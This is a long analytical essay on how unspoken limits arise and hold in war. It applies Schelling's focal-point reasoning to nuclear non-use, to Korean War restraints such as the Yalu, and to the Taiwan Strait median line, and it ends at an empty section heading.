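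Non-use in Korea was not a convention in Lewis's sense, because Washington would have had much the same reasons to hold back whether or not it expected Moscow to do so. China and North Korea had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had a few and did not use them either, but the American debates were mostly about what the bomb would achieve and how allies would react. Schelling's account therefore explains less about why Truman held back than about how his restraint later became part of a tradition of non-use.

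### Schelling's argument for "none"

Schelling set out that account in "Nuclear Weapons and Limited War", Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*. By 1960 the United States had small nuclear weapons that ground troops could use, as well as nuclear depth charges and nuclear rockets for use against aircraft. Some strategists concluded that a small nuclear weapon was just another weapon, and that using one need not affect the limits of a war. Schelling accepted most of their facts but rejected their conclusion.

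1. The effects of small nuclear weapons no longer give much reason to treat them as different from other weapons.
2. The limits of a war do not come from the effects of weapons. A limit holds when each side recognises it and knows that the other does.
3. Two enemies who can't negotiate can only recognise a limit that stands out from the alternatives.
4. Nuclear weapons come in so many sizes, and armies can deliver and use them in so many ways, that no partial limit stands out.
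5. "None" does stand out, and both sides already expect nuclear weapons to be treated as different.
6. So if both sides want some limit on nuclear weapons, "none" is the one they are likely to find.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Schelling thought that small, accurate weapons made limited nuclear war harder to control, even though they offer more choices, because they leave too many places to draw the line. A rule of "some gas" would have failed for the same reason.

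The fifth step rests on history. Schelling's opponents asked why nobody proposed banning bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. He answered that armies have a tradition of using bows and arrows whenever it suits them, and no such tradition for atomic weapons. Both sides expected that atomic weapons might stay unused, even though governments said they were ready to use them and even where using them would bring a tactical advantage. Schelling did not claim that this made atomic weapons morally special.

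The first premise was much less true in Korea than in 1960. Avey's figures imply that the average American bomb in 1950 had the power of about 32,000 tons of TNT. The combined power of twenty such bombs, measured in tons of TNT, would have matched the weight of all the conventional bombs that American aircraft dropped on Korea in three years. Truman and Attlee could see that such a weapon was different without relying on a convention. Smaller weapons were only starting to arrive by 1953, when 291 of the 1,169 American warheads were non-strategic, so Schelling's argument matters most for the period after the armistice.

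### Writing down the same limit

Schelling proposed a test like his earlier puzzles. Without consulting anyone, each person writes down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use or who may use them, or they may write "no nuclear weapons at all" or "no limits at all". They win a prize only if their answers agree. He did not run the test, but he predicted that complicated answers would have few matches or none.

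Suppose, for example, that 100 people take part. Forty write "none", 12 write "only in reply to a nuclear attack", eight write "no limits" and five write "never on cities". The other 35 write careful rules of their own, no two of them the same. Someone who wrote "none" has a 39 percent chance of matching a partner drawn at random from the rest. The chance is 11 percent for "only in reply to a nuclear attack", 7 percent for "no limits" and 4 percent for "never on cities". The 35 who wrote their own rules cannot match anyone, however sensible those rules are.

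If those 35 learn that only matching matters, and all switch to "none", each person who wrote "none" has a 75 percent chance of a match. The chance that two people picked at random match rises from 18 percent to 58 percent.

Complicated rules are hard to agree on because people have to agree on every part. Suppose two people each choose a rule at random from ten limits on weapon size, three lists of targets and three sets of circumstances for use. There are 90 possible rules, so they will match about once in 90 tries. Real people would match more often because they favor round numbers, but each extra clause would still give them another chance to differ.

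People who only want to match in the test could settle on "no limits at all", which is as simple as "none". In a real war the two sides' preferences may decide between them, but a government with a thousand warheads facing an enemy that has no warheads may not prefer "none". Tradition can favour "none", as in Schelling's fifth step, but then the test measures the strength of an existing tradition and can't explain how it began.

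"Only in reply to a nuclear attack" is a more awkward rival to "none", because it is also simple and, if both sides keep to it, neither ever uses a nuclear weapon. Two players who wrote "none" and "only in reply" would lose the prize, although two armies that followed those rules would never break either of them. Schelling's test is therefore stricter than war in this respect, but it is easier in another, because the players want the same prize. He said that the test doesn't prove which limits are stable. He thought it showed that qualities such as simplicity can be tested objectively, because people either match or they don't.

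### What using one bomb would change

In Appendix A, Schelling analyzed the tradition of non-use without arguing against nuclear weapons. He told those who wanted the freedom to use them that they had even more reason to pay attention to the tradition, because they would have to weaken it first. Otherwise an enemy might see the use of a single small weapon as a sign that all limits had gone. He suggested that using nuclear explosives to move earth in poor countries would blur the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, and that negotiating a ban on nuclear tests would sharpen it.

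He also expected the inhibition to be much weaker after the first use. A government could not use atomic weapons in one war because that was convenient and then count on both sides abstaining in the next. Other limits might end too. He wondered whether some sanctuaries, perhaps including ships at sea, had existed only because everyone assumed that nuclear weapons would not be used. If that was true in Korea, an atomic strike on Chinese troops might have exposed the American fleet to attack.

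Schelling's example was Quemoy, an island near the Chinese coast held by the Nationalists, which the communists shelled in 1954 and 1958. If the United States defended it with nuclear weapons, he thought, the fate of the island would quickly matter less than the precedent for what nuclear weapons were for. The Chinese or the Russians might use nuclear weapons in return, even if this did not help them take the island, to avoid accepting a rule that only Americans could use them.

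### From restraint to tradition

Eisenhower's government tried to end the tradition of non-use. At a meeting of the National Security Council on 11 February 1953, during the Korean War, Dulles said that the government should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said that the government had to find some way to "remove the taboo" from using atomic weapons. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

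These statements are good evidence that the inhibition was real, since they come from people who wanted to be rid of it. They also show that less than eight years after Hiroshima, and after two and a half years of war in Korea without atomic weapons, the American secretary of state already felt that something other than military judgment was holding his government back. *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* (Jennings, 2014) treats the decision not to use the bomb there as a precarious beginning for the tradition of non-use, because American leaders had seriously considered using it.

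The Eisenhower administration found it easier to threaten to use nuclear weapons than to get them accepted as ordinary weapons. Arms Control Wonk lists the three occasions on which Dulles claimed that going to the brink of war had worked: Korea in 1953, Indochina in 1954 and the islands off Taiwan in 1954 and 1955. Each threat was aimed at China, which had no nuclear weapons. In March 1955 Eisenhower said in public that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But he never used them, and each crisis that ended without a nuclear explosion added to the record of non-use he was trying to play down.

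The American governments that made these threats kept the convention of non-use, but they also helped persuade China to get a weapon that the convention would have to cover. In 1956, as Avey recounts, Mao Zedong said that China could not do without the bomb if it did not want to be bullied, and China tested one in 1964.

Each earlier decision not to use nuclear weapons had its own military and political reasons, but by then a new president was treating the record itself as a reason for restraint. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson said that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. He added that no nation had used the atom against another for 19 years, and that to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". Truman could not have made that argument in 1950, when the record was only five years long.

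In a new preface to his book in 1980, Schelling wrote that everyone could be thankful that Appendix A was not out of date. He meant that its starting point, that nobody had used an atomic weapon since Nagasaki, was still true.

### Brodie's case against the firebreak

In the 1960s American strategists began to call the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a firebreak, after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. Those who relied on it wanted the United States and its allies to build larger conventional forces in Europe, so that they could fight a big war there without using nuclear weapons. Brodie agreed that the distinction existed, and he called the idea that the atomic bomb was just another weapon "flagrantly insensitive". But he disputed whether the United States should strengthen the distinction and rely on it for its safety.

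Brodie complained that the firebreak theory relied on a mechanical barrier and paid too little attention to what the enemy wanted or feared. Its advocates argued that a limit on the size of nuclear weapons would fail because an enemy could mistake a small explosion for a larger one, or pretend to. Brodie replied that they never asked whether the enemy would want to, and that an enemy afraid of a larger war would have every reason to judge the size correctly. For the same reason, he thought that using a few nuclear weapons, or threatening to, might stop a war from growing.

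Brodie also thought that the barrier could encourage fighting below it. If both sides believe that only nuclear weapons will lead to a general war, they have less reason to avoid escalating conventional fighting. His main evidence was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union, whose military writers seemed to reject the firebreak, backed down quickly, apparently because its leaders thought any fighting with Americans was extremely dangerous. He suspected that if they had believed in a firebreak, they might have let the crisis get worse before giving way.

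Brodie drew a similar lesson from Korea, more tentatively. He thought that watching the Americans fight for months without nuclear weapons, sometimes desperately, might have helped persuade the Chinese that they could safely enter the war. Avey's evidence makes this hard to settle. Chinese leaders did worry about the American arsenal, but they worried more about American troops on the Yalu, and they set out conditions for entering the war as early as July 1950. A few nuclear bombs that summer might have frightened them off or convinced them that they would be attacked next.

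Brodie's strongest point is that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too. Schelling would have agreed, since he thought a limit's authority came from shared expectations. They differed over whether the Soviet Union recognized this limit. Soviet officials continued to deny that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. But during the 1960s their government spent heavily on non-nuclear forces for Europe, including aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. These forces would have been useless in a war certain to turn nuclear at once. The spending suggests that Moscow took the distinction more seriously than its public doctrine indicated, which weakens Brodie's case for treating the firebreak as an American idea. It doesn't answer his worry that a trusted firebreak makes conventional war more tempting.

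His own account also shows the tradition growing. During the Quemoy crisis of 1958, he recalled, some Americans insisted that the country should intervene with nuclear weapons or not at all. By 1965 he doubted that anyone would say this about a similar crisis. Nearly all professional officers agreed by then that nuclear weapons should not be used in small military operations, although they would have disagreed about how large an operation had to be before they could be used.

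### How strong the inhibition is now

Avey counts 16 wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and 19 in which neither side did. No government used a nuclear weapon in any of the 16, although the enemy could not have retaliated with its own.

The record may make this inhibition look stronger than it is. If Avey is right, states without nuclear weapons choose and conduct their wars so as not to threaten a nuclear power's survival, territory or most important forces. Most of these wars, then, never gave a nuclear government a strong reason to break the tradition. A better test would be a war that a nuclear power was losing on its own territory, and there have been very few.

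*Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow, 2023) reports that American officials since the Obama administration have repeatedly said they think the risk of an adversary using nuclear weapons is rising. Costlow, an analyst at an American defence institute, wrote it after Russia renewed its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because he thought press reports described every reason for Russia to escalate and left out the reasons for restraint. He lists seven reasons for restraint in a war against a country without nuclear weapons: using them could draw in other states, alienate allies, look like weakness, be out of proportion to the war's aims, push other countries to get their own, lose support at home, or seem immoral.

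Truman's advisers would have recognised several of the restraints on Costlow's list, above all the concern about allies. Costlow thinks morality is unlikely to restrain Russia or China much. If he is right, the tradition would depend mostly on the penalties other governments could impose. He reasons about what might restrain a leader, and says plainly that his list does not predict what any leader will do.

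North Korea strains the tradition in a different way. Arms Control Wonk describes its doctrine as threatening nuclear use against conventional forces in the region while holding back longer-range weapons to threaten the enemy's homeland. North Korean warnings often stress that events could run out of control. A government that depends on such threats needs its enemies to believe it might break the tradition, even if it never intends to. Arms Control Wonk concludes that if some states deliberately preserve a risk of nuclear war to deter their enemies, another use of the weapons is "all but inevitable" sooner or later.

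## What salience explains and what fear explains

Truman's reasons for keeping atomic bombs out of Korea had little to do with what his enemies expected of him. If the same is true of the other limits, then Schelling showed how enemies could settle on a limit without showing that these enemies did. He never set out his case about Korea as a numbered argument, but it comes to something like this:

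1. Each government that could have widened the war preferred to keep it limited.
2. They could not negotiate the limits, so each needed limits that the other would recognise anyway.
3. Few possible limits stood out from the alternatives.
4. Each side expected the other to notice those few, so they settled on them.
5. Each side then kept to them because, once a limit was gone, the two might not find a new one in time.

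### Who wanted a small war?

Both sides wavered in their wish to keep the war small. At the end of December 1950 MacArthur asked to widen the war against China. Records that the State Department later published show that the Joint Chiefs largely adopted his recommendations on 12 January 1951, then turned against them.

Early in October 1950, while urging Mao to send troops, Stalin wrote that they should not fear a big war with the United States, and that if one was inevitable, it was better to fight it now than in a few years. In June 1951 he advised Mao not to hurry the war, saying that a long one taught Chinese soldiers modern warfare and hurt Truman's government. Slantchev thinks Stalin's main aim all along was to keep China dependent on Moscow. By the end of October 1950, China was at war with the United States in a way that did not activate its defence treaty with the Soviet Union, an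 outcome Slantchev calls better than anything Stalin could have hoped for.

Still, the argument only requires that each government preferred the limited war to a general one. Stalin's conduct fits this preference better than his letter does, since he kept his own ships away while trying to talk Mao into fighting. Kathryn Weathersby, a historian of the Soviet side of the war, told American RadioWorks that Stalin was afraid of war with the United States, and that American leaders were just as afraid of a third world war.

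Schelling also saw that before a war, a government may not want limits to look possible, because an enemy who expects the fighting to stay small is more willing to start it. He thought that once war began, the two sides' interests came together because both badly needed a stopping place. But the problem persisted in Korea, and it may be one reason American generals wanted to spare Manchuria without promising to.

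### Whom did the limits have to be clear to?

Unlike the strangers in Schelling's puzzles, the governments in Korea could communicate, through the Indian ambassador, the Security Council, the radio and, from July 1951, a negotiating table. The more serious objection is that the American limits were orders to American officers. In the lecture *National Policy and Military Strategy*, Gibby, a historian at the US Military Academy, argues that Truman invented strategy "on the fly" to suit his policies and political interests, with allies who desperately wanted to avoid a wider war. A president in that position needs rules that a headstrong general can't reinterpret and a nervous ally can understand. "Do not cross the river" would serve him well even if the enemy never heard of it. So the plainness of a limit doesn't show whether it was meant for the enemy, the general or the allies.

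Even the American command found some limits unclear. General Collins, the Army's chief of staff, wrote that the commander in the Far East did not clearly know "the limits of his authority" until he received new instructions at the end of May 1951, eleven months into the war.

But some decisions did take into account what the enemy would think. The Joint Chiefs worried about how China would interpret an attack on the Yalu bridges. Gibby credits Ridgway with trying to hurt the Chinese "just enough, but not so much that they might escalate the conflict". Fighting that way requires guessing what the enemy will infer from each offensive.

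Truman's public promises about the Chinese border could have worked like the lone proposal of the letter R in Schelling's puzzle if China's leaders had had less reason to doubt them.

### The lines that stood out and gave way

The claim that few limits stood out is hard to reconcile with the first week of the war. Truman at first committed only air and naval forces, and only south of the 38th parallel. Both restrictions were of the sort Schelling recommended. The parallel was a line on everybody's map, and ships and aircraft differ in kind from ground troops. He praised a similar limit in Indochina, where the United States gave the French army equipment but no soldiers, and he thought that if American aircraft had joined in, the enemy could have recognised that the United States was limiting itself to air power. In Korea, Truman dropped both restrictions within a week of the invasion.

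Schelling could accept this without much difficulty, since he claimed only to know where to look for the terms of a limit, not how likely a limit was. But his premise then explains less, because salience only narrows the places where a limit might settle to a short list, and something else determines which one it is.

It is also unclear what the two sides settled on together. In the puzzles, players win by choosing the same thing. In Korea the Americans spared Antung while their enemies spared Japan and Pusan, and neither side's choice had to match the other's. The best reply is that both sides were applying one rule, to fight only in Korea. Schelling explains how such a rule could arise without talks. "Local aggression defines a place", he wrote, and a government that retaliates somewhere else gives its enemy no idea where it will stop.

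That rule covers Manchuria, the Soviet Union and Japan, but not Pusan, which is in Korea. Secrecy may be a simpler part of the explanation for Pusan. According to Weathersby, Moscow disguised its pilots and barred them from flying over territory held by the UN. A pilot shot down there could have been captured, exposing the operation. The need for secrecy would have kept Soviet planes away from Pusan whatever the Americans did in Manchuria.

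### What did they fear?

In Schelling's account, governments fear losing the rules. The American records mostly describe a more ordinary fear, that a particular enemy would do a particular thing. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), American leaders came to worry about facing direct Soviet aggression in one area and Soviet-backed aggression in others at the same time, without the forces to meet both, so they felt compelled to restrain their operations in Korea. A government with that worry would hold back even if it had never thought about rules.

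Several limits broke, too, without taking the rest with them, which suggests that governments could often do without new rules.

Fear also seems to explain part of what salience was supposed to explain. China's treaty with the Soviet Union made attacking China itself riskier than attacking Chinese soldiers in Korea. The treaty's protection began at the border, so Americans would still have had a reason to stop at the Yalu even if the river had not stood out to them.

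But the treaty did not make Soviet retaliation automatic. On Slantchev's account, Stalin reneged on it when he refused China air cover for the crossing of the Yalu. Moscow could therefore have chosen how to answer an attack on Manchuria, and its choice would have depended partly on what it thought the Americans meant to do next. Schelling's argument is strongest here, but he did not think expectations could replace fear, either. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted by Isegoria, he says that the understanding about poison gas was voluntary and "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use".

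### Halperin and Foot

Other scholars have explained the limits with little or no use of focal points. The American political scientist Morton Halperin looked to each government's political aims. He published an article, *The limiting process in the Korean war* (Halperin, 1963), and a book on limited war in the same year. *Limited War* (Pruitt, 1984), a thesis by an American naval officer, quotes the book's view that major powers join local wars for the "expected political effects" and not for what they win on the battlefield. If so, taking a target can leave a government worse off. Bombing Antung, for example, might have helped the UN army but damaged Washington's relations with its allies enough to outweigh the gain.

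Pruitt cites Brodie's view that in the nuclear age governments keep wars limited mainly by restraining their means, and concludes that they then have to settle for smaller aims. Washington learned this only after it had set out to unify Korea.

Rosemary Foot's *The Wrong War* (1985) finds that American officials repeatedly reconsidered widening the war, and that the United States came closer to doing it than the phrase "limited war" suggests. In her account, they held back mainly because of how they expected Moscow to respond, their allies' objections and the limits of American strength. All of these could have changed, and some did, so the limits on the war look less like a settled rule than a decision Washington had to keep making.

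Halperin and Foot explain better than Schelling why Washington held back. But, at least at this level of generality, neither Halperin's account nor Foot's explains why a government with these worries would stop at a river rather than ten miles short of it or ten miles beyond.

### Did anyone think there was a bargain?

The U.S. Joint Chiefs suspected that the enemy's restraint was connected to their own, but that is weaker than believing that the enemy was holding back in exchange.

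The evidence from the other side points to separate motives. Mao went to war expecting the United States to bomb Chinese cities, and Stalin ordered his ships away before the Manchurian airfields had become an issue. Two years without such bombing may have led China's leaders to believe by 1952 that there was a tacit bargain, but that is a guess.

The American and Soviet governments' silence about the Soviet pilots is the best evidence of cooperation. Austin Carson told E-International Relations in an interview that limited war is "hard to pull off". If the river and the border had been enough to keep the war limited, the two governments would have had less need to hide what was happening above them. But even here, each had its own reason to keep quiet, and that reason would have remained if the other had talked.

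### Why there were limits, and why they fell there

In Korea, fear of a wider war and the conspicuousness of a line usually occurred together, so it is hard to tell which one kept a limit in place. The useful cases are those where only one was present.

| American limit | Did it stand out? | Did Washington fear that crossing it would widen the war? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks across the Yalu | Yes | Yes | Held, apart from stray or unauthorised flights |
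| No attacks on Soviet territory | Yes | Yes | Held, apart from a mistaken raid |
| No ground troops, June 1950 | Yes | Not enough to stop | Gone within a week |
| The 38th parallel, October 1950 | Yes | Little; most officials doubted China's warning | Crossed |
| Staying "well clear" of the Soviet border | No | Yes, though officials disagreed | Argued over for months |
| Non-Korean troops south of the waist | No | Somewhat | Moved, then dropped |

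Limits lasted only where the Americans were afraid and the line was easy to see. When they had little fear, they crossed lines that everyone could see. Where they were afraid but had no visible line, as at the port of Rashin, they bombed, stopped, and then asked to bomb again. So fear seems to have determined whether there would be a limit, and salience whether it stayed in one place.

The evidence in this table is weaker than it looks. There are only six cases, all American, and anyone filling in the middle columns already knows the last one, which may bias the entries. The effects of salience and fear are also hard to separate, because the treaty between Moscow and Beijing made the border frightening as well as conspicuous. I would put more weight on Rashin and the parallel than on the rows where all the columns agree.

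### The limits that people forget

Lists of the limits kept in the Korean War leave out "air and naval forces only" because that limit lasted less than a week. People make these lists by looking back at the limits that lasted, and almost any limit that lasted has some feature that makes it look like the natural place to stop.

Three years of survival is also weaker evidence of a limit's strength than it seems. Suppose a limit has a 5 percent chance of breaking in any month. It would survive the 37 months of the war about 15 percent of the time. If a war began with a dozen such limits, about two on average would reach the armistice. Those two would look solid, though they had been as fragile as the ten that broke. In April 1951, when atomic bombs were crossing the Pacific and conditional permission had been given to strike Manchuria, the limits that survived looked fragile to the people in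 charge of them.

Secrecy distorts the record in a different way. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that in the early 1990s, interviews with former Soviet pilots and access to Soviet archives revealed two years of covert air combat with Americans. Before then, when Schelling and Halperin were both writing, someone working from the public record could have counted the absence of Soviet forces as another limit that held.

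Hindsight can also make crossing a limit look more dangerous than it was. The Americans never bombed the Manchurian airfields, so nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have gone to war over them, as some officials feared.

### Telling a convention from a coincidence

Two shopkeepers on the same street may both close on Sundays because each is devout. They look as if they have an understanding, but if one starts opening, the other will stay closed. If instead each closes only because the other does, the practice ends once one of them opens. Under Lewis's definition, only the second practice could be a convention.

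In Korea, each side kept some limits even when the other side did not. Chinese guns fired across the Yalu, Chinese armies crossed it and Soviet pilots flew over it, but the American order against attacking across the river stayed the same. American planes hit Manchuria and Siberia by mistake and later bombed the power plants on the river, but Japan and Pusan stayed safe. This looks more like separate decisions than a convention, though a convention can also tolerate small breaches. Only a large breach, such as a mass raid on Pusan, would have shown which explanation was right. Washington had told at least its allies how it would respond to such a raid, so the American limit depended on the enemy's conduct above some level of violence.

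Without a large breach, the best evidence would be a document giving the reason at the time. A Chinese staff paper from 1952 on why the bombers stayed at home would be better evidence than any inference from their absence. The restraint was weakness if the paper said that the planes would not get through, and deterrence if it said that the Americans would destroy Antung in reply. To be evidence of a convention, the paper would need some sign that Chinese officers thought the Americans were keeping to a limit, expected them to go on keeping to it, and believed that the Americans expected the same of China.

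Dates would also help. An order to spare Pusan would fit an exchange only if it came after Truman's assurances about the border. The wording of protests would help too. When American planes strayed into Manchuria, China complained that they had violated its territory, as any government would. A complaint that the Americans had broken the rules of the war in Korea would have been much better evidence that Beijing thought such rules existed.

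## How an unmarked line gains and loses authority

Even if a Chinese staff paper were found proving that officers in Beijing expected the Americans to stop at the Yalu, it might not explain how they came to expect it. The river and the border are part of the explanation, but air forces have also stopped for decades at lines that follow no river or coast. Chinese military aircraft kept to their own half of the Taiwan Strait for most of the second half of the twentieth century, although the median line existed only on maps. In October 2026 they crossed it on 16 days out of 31.

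### Where the expectation comes from

Someone usually has to propose the line. American officers proposed the 38th parallel in 1945, and an American general drew the line down the Taiwan Strait ten years later. The other side doesn't have to agree openly. Beijing never accepted the strait line, but its pilots knew where it ran and how Taiwan's pilots would interpret a crossing.

Both sides also have to be able to find the same line. In Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, the two armies marked a ceasefire line on maps in 1949 and a revised version, the Line of Control, in 1972. The mapped line stopped at a grid point called NJ9842, short of the high glaciers, and the 1949 agreement said only that it continued north to them. India and Pakistan disagreed about which direction that meant. In 1984 Indian troops occupied the Siachen glacier, where the two sides had no shared line, and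 the armies fought there for years.

After that, the line needs a record of being kept. But a year without a crossing is weak evidence if nobody had much reason to cross. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the enemy has decided to keep a limit or just hasn't broken it yet. The second kind of enemy breaks it in one quiet month out of 20, but in four out of five months when a crossing would bring a real advantage. After 12 quiet months without a crossing, the observer should think there is a 65 percent chance that the enemy is keeping the limit. A single month in which the enemy had good reason to cross and didn't would raise the chance from 50 to 83 percent. By this reasoning, Chinese commanders could have learned more from December 1950, when the UN army was running south and American bombers still left Manchuria alone, than from a calm year later in the war.

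A line also gains authority more easily if there is no other candidate. The middle of a strait has the same advantage as a fifty-fifty split, because anyone who proposes a line ten miles to one side has to explain why it shouldn't be twenty.

### Young's model of remembered play

In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young showed how a record of past behaviour can turn into a convention. In his model, players drawn at random from a large population each time play the same game over and over. Each player learns a sample of what others did in the past and makes the best reply to it, apart from occasional mistakes. Unlike David Lewis, Young does not require common knowledge. His players need to know some of what others did, but not what others know.

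In an example with invented numbers, Blue and Red officers meet at a line, a new pair each time. If both hold back, each earns 4. If both cross, each earns 2. If only one crosses, he earns 3 and the other earns nothing. An officer who thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from crossing, so he should hold back only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Each officer hears what the other side did in five of the last ten meetings, picked at random, and uses the share of those meetings in which it held back as his estimate of *p*.

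Suppose that everyone has held back for as long as anyone remembers, and one Blue officer crosses by mistake. A Red officer who hears about it still counts four in five who held back, which is enough for him to hold back too. After ten more meetings, the mistake has dropped out of memory. But if two Blue officers in a row cross by mistake, a Red officer who hears about both counts only three in five, and he crosses. Each Red officer has a 22 percent chance of hearing about both, and nine of them will meet Blue while both mistakes are still in memory, so the chance that at least one crosses in reply is about 90 percent. Blue officers then start hearing about Red crossings, and the habit of holding back may collapse.

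Once everyone crosses, an officer will hold back only if he hears that the other side did so in four cases out of five. Restoring the limit therefore takes at least four mistakes, while two can be enough to break it. If officers make mistakes once in a hundred meetings, the chance of a particular pair of mistakes is one in 10,000, and of a particular set of four, one in 100 million. Young proved that when mistakes are rare, one convention will typically hold almost all the time in the long run. Here it is the convention of crossing, although everyone would be better off if both sides held back.

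The result depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If both sides get 0.5 instead of 2 when both cross, an officer needs only a one-in-three chance that the other side will hold back to do so himself. It then takes four crossings to break the limit and two cases of restraint to restore it. This may partly explain why the Yalu limit was so sturdy. Chinese guns fired across the river and Chinese armies crossed it, but the Americans could tolerate being the only side that kept to the limit.

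Unlike Young's players, governments are few, remember much more than ten meetings, and often cross a line on purpose. They can also consider how their actions will affect the line later, whereas his players respond only to past meetings. A government can therefore hold back after an enemy's crossing to save the line, or cross repeatedly to teach everyone that it no longer holds.

### New borders on old lines

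If a record of use gives a line its authority, new borders should work better when they follow lines that people already know. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, tested this on the new international borders of the twentieth century that came from secession, partition or the use of force. They collected new data to see whether those borders followed the spread of national groups, terrain an army could defend, or earlier administrative frontiers, such as provincial or colonial boundaries.

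The borders followed the old administrative frontiers. Carter and Goemans argue that such a frontier gives a new state's negotiators a line to settle on in the short term and afterwards lets people on both sides coordinate, presumably because officials and residents already know which side they are on. Borders drawn along earlier frontiers had fewer territorial disputes later, and those disputes were much less likely to lead to a military confrontation.

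This is the best evidence that precedent has some effect, because it doesn't depend on one famous case. But it is still only a correlation. Governments that can agree to use an old provincial boundary may get on better to begin with, and a frontier that has survived for a century may lie where few people want to fight over it. Korea fits the pattern, though it is only one case. The 38th parallel cut through existing provinces, and the two states that grew out of the occupation zones were at war over the whole peninsula two years after they were formed.

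Old lines can also start disputes, because a government that dislikes the present line can pick an older one that suits it better. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* measures how much the borders in an area have shifted over time, and finds that governments make more claims, and make them sooner, in places with many past boundaries. The link remains when the measure leaves out the borders of states that existed after 1815. A single old line seems to calm a border but several seem to unsettle it, as one would expect from Schelling's map with one river and several roads.

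Old boundaries don't always cause trouble, though. *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* (2021) maps European boundaries from 1650 to 1790 and finds that they affected where governments later made territorial claims only when the European system was in crisis. It finds the same timing in the rest of the world. The line in the Taiwan Strait also changed abruptly, each time after a political shock.

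### The median line of the Taiwan Strait

The United States drew the median line to keep Chinese and Taiwanese aircraft apart. *2022 in ADIZ Violations* (2023), by the defence analyst Ben Lewis, dates it to 1954, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) credits it to General Benjamin Davis Jr. in 1955. The line had no legal force. According to *Breaking the Barrier*, no Chinese military aircraft crossed it until 1999, when Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, called relations with Beijing "special state-to-state" relations.

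Not all of those 44 years count as restraint. For much of that time Taiwan had the better aircraft and American backing, so crossing was a serious risk for Chinese pilots. Taiwan did not treat the line as binding on itself, since its pilots flew American U-2 spy planes over the mainland in the 1960s. As with the port of Pusan, military weakness may explain some of what later looked like a convention.

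The record of crossings is also inconsistent. In October 2020 Taiwan's defence minister said that Chinese aircraft had flown 49 sorties across the median line that year, the most in any year since 1990, according to Focus Taiwan's *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years* (2020). But Ben Lewis's figures imply only about 23 known crossings in all the years before August 2022. Nobody seems to have kept a careful public count while the line was still generally respected.

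Chinese jets crossed the median line during visits to Taiwan by two senior American officials in 2020, as Business Recorder's *Taiwan says Chinese jets made record 380 incursions in 2020* (2021) reported. That September, after one round of crossings, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there was no so-called median line. For almost two years afterward, however, Chinese aircraft mostly flew in the far southwest of Taiwan's air defence identification zone, a wide area, reaching well beyond Taiwan's own airspace, where Taiwan tracks and identifies aircraft.

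The change came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China held its largest exercises around the island up to that time and sent 302 aircraft across the line that month. The crossings continued after the exercises ended, with another 261 from September to December.

The table gives the yearly counts. The figures for 2020 come from statements by Taiwanese defence officials, and the later ones mostly from the defence ministry's daily reports. A dash means the analysts give no comparable figure.

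| Year | Entered Taiwan's zone | Crossed the median line | All aircraft detected around Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | 49 by early October | – |
| 2021 | 972 | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,737 | 564 | – |
| 2023 | 1,703 | – | 4,711 |
| 2024 | 3,070 | 366 in October alone | 5,105 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 222 in October alone | 5,709 |
| 2026 | – | 137 in October alone | 2,264 by the end of October |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Ma and Tang (2025), *Military Implications of PLA Aircraft Incursions in Taiwan’s Airspace 2024*. They label the numbers in the second column as crossings of the median line, but their totals almost match other analysts' counts of aircraft entering the zone. Aircraft can enter the southwest of the zone without crossing the line, so the label probably overstates the crossings. The 2025 zone figure comes from Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), *Tracking China’s Increased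 Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, and the 2025 total comes from a report by Taiwan's ruling party, which Taiwan News covered.

Flights have fallen sharply since then. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, counts about half as many in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. But the line has not regained its authority. Of the 232 flights in October 2026, 59 percent crossed it, compared with about 70 percent of a larger number a year earlier. The lulls also seem to follow politics rather than respect for the line. Only 15 aircraft appeared from 24 to 28 September, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and 23 came on 30 September alone.

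Taiwan could not afford to send fighters up to meet every Chinese flight. By October 2020 its forces had spent more than NT$30 billion, 8.7 percent of the defence ministry's budget, on intercepting and monitoring Chinese aircraft. In March 2021 the ministry stopped doing this and began tracking the flights with ground-based missiles instead. The decision made sense because the fighters were old and expensive to maintain, but it also meant that by the time the large crossings began, Chinese pilots had already learned that many of their flights would meet no aircraft.

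Taiwan's defence ministry began publicising the flights in September 2020, issuing reports with maps of the flight paths. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks these reports helped foreign governments justify their support for Taiwan, but they did not lead other countries to do anything that slowed the flights. They may even have weakened the line a little, because everyone could see each day that aircraft had crossed it and that nothing had followed. In Korea the two superpowers hid the Soviet pilots, and the limit on open war between them survived. Beijing, however, wanted people to see its aircraft, so silence in Taipei would probably not have saved the line.

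With the median line gone, the next conspicuous limits are two that international law recognises around any coast, the edge of the contiguous zone at 24 nautical miles and the edge of territorial waters at 12. In March 2023 Ben Lewis wrote that nobody had publicly tracked a Chinese military aircraft inside Taiwan's territorial airspace. But Lin and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in December 2025 with several zones that reached well inside the 12-mile limit, during which Chinese forces reportedly fired rockets into the contiguous zone. China did not repeat some of what it had done in 2022, such as firing ballistic missiles over the island. Schelling's worry that enemies who lose one line may not find another in time applies only partly here, because a second line exists, though China has started to push against it.

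### The Line of Control

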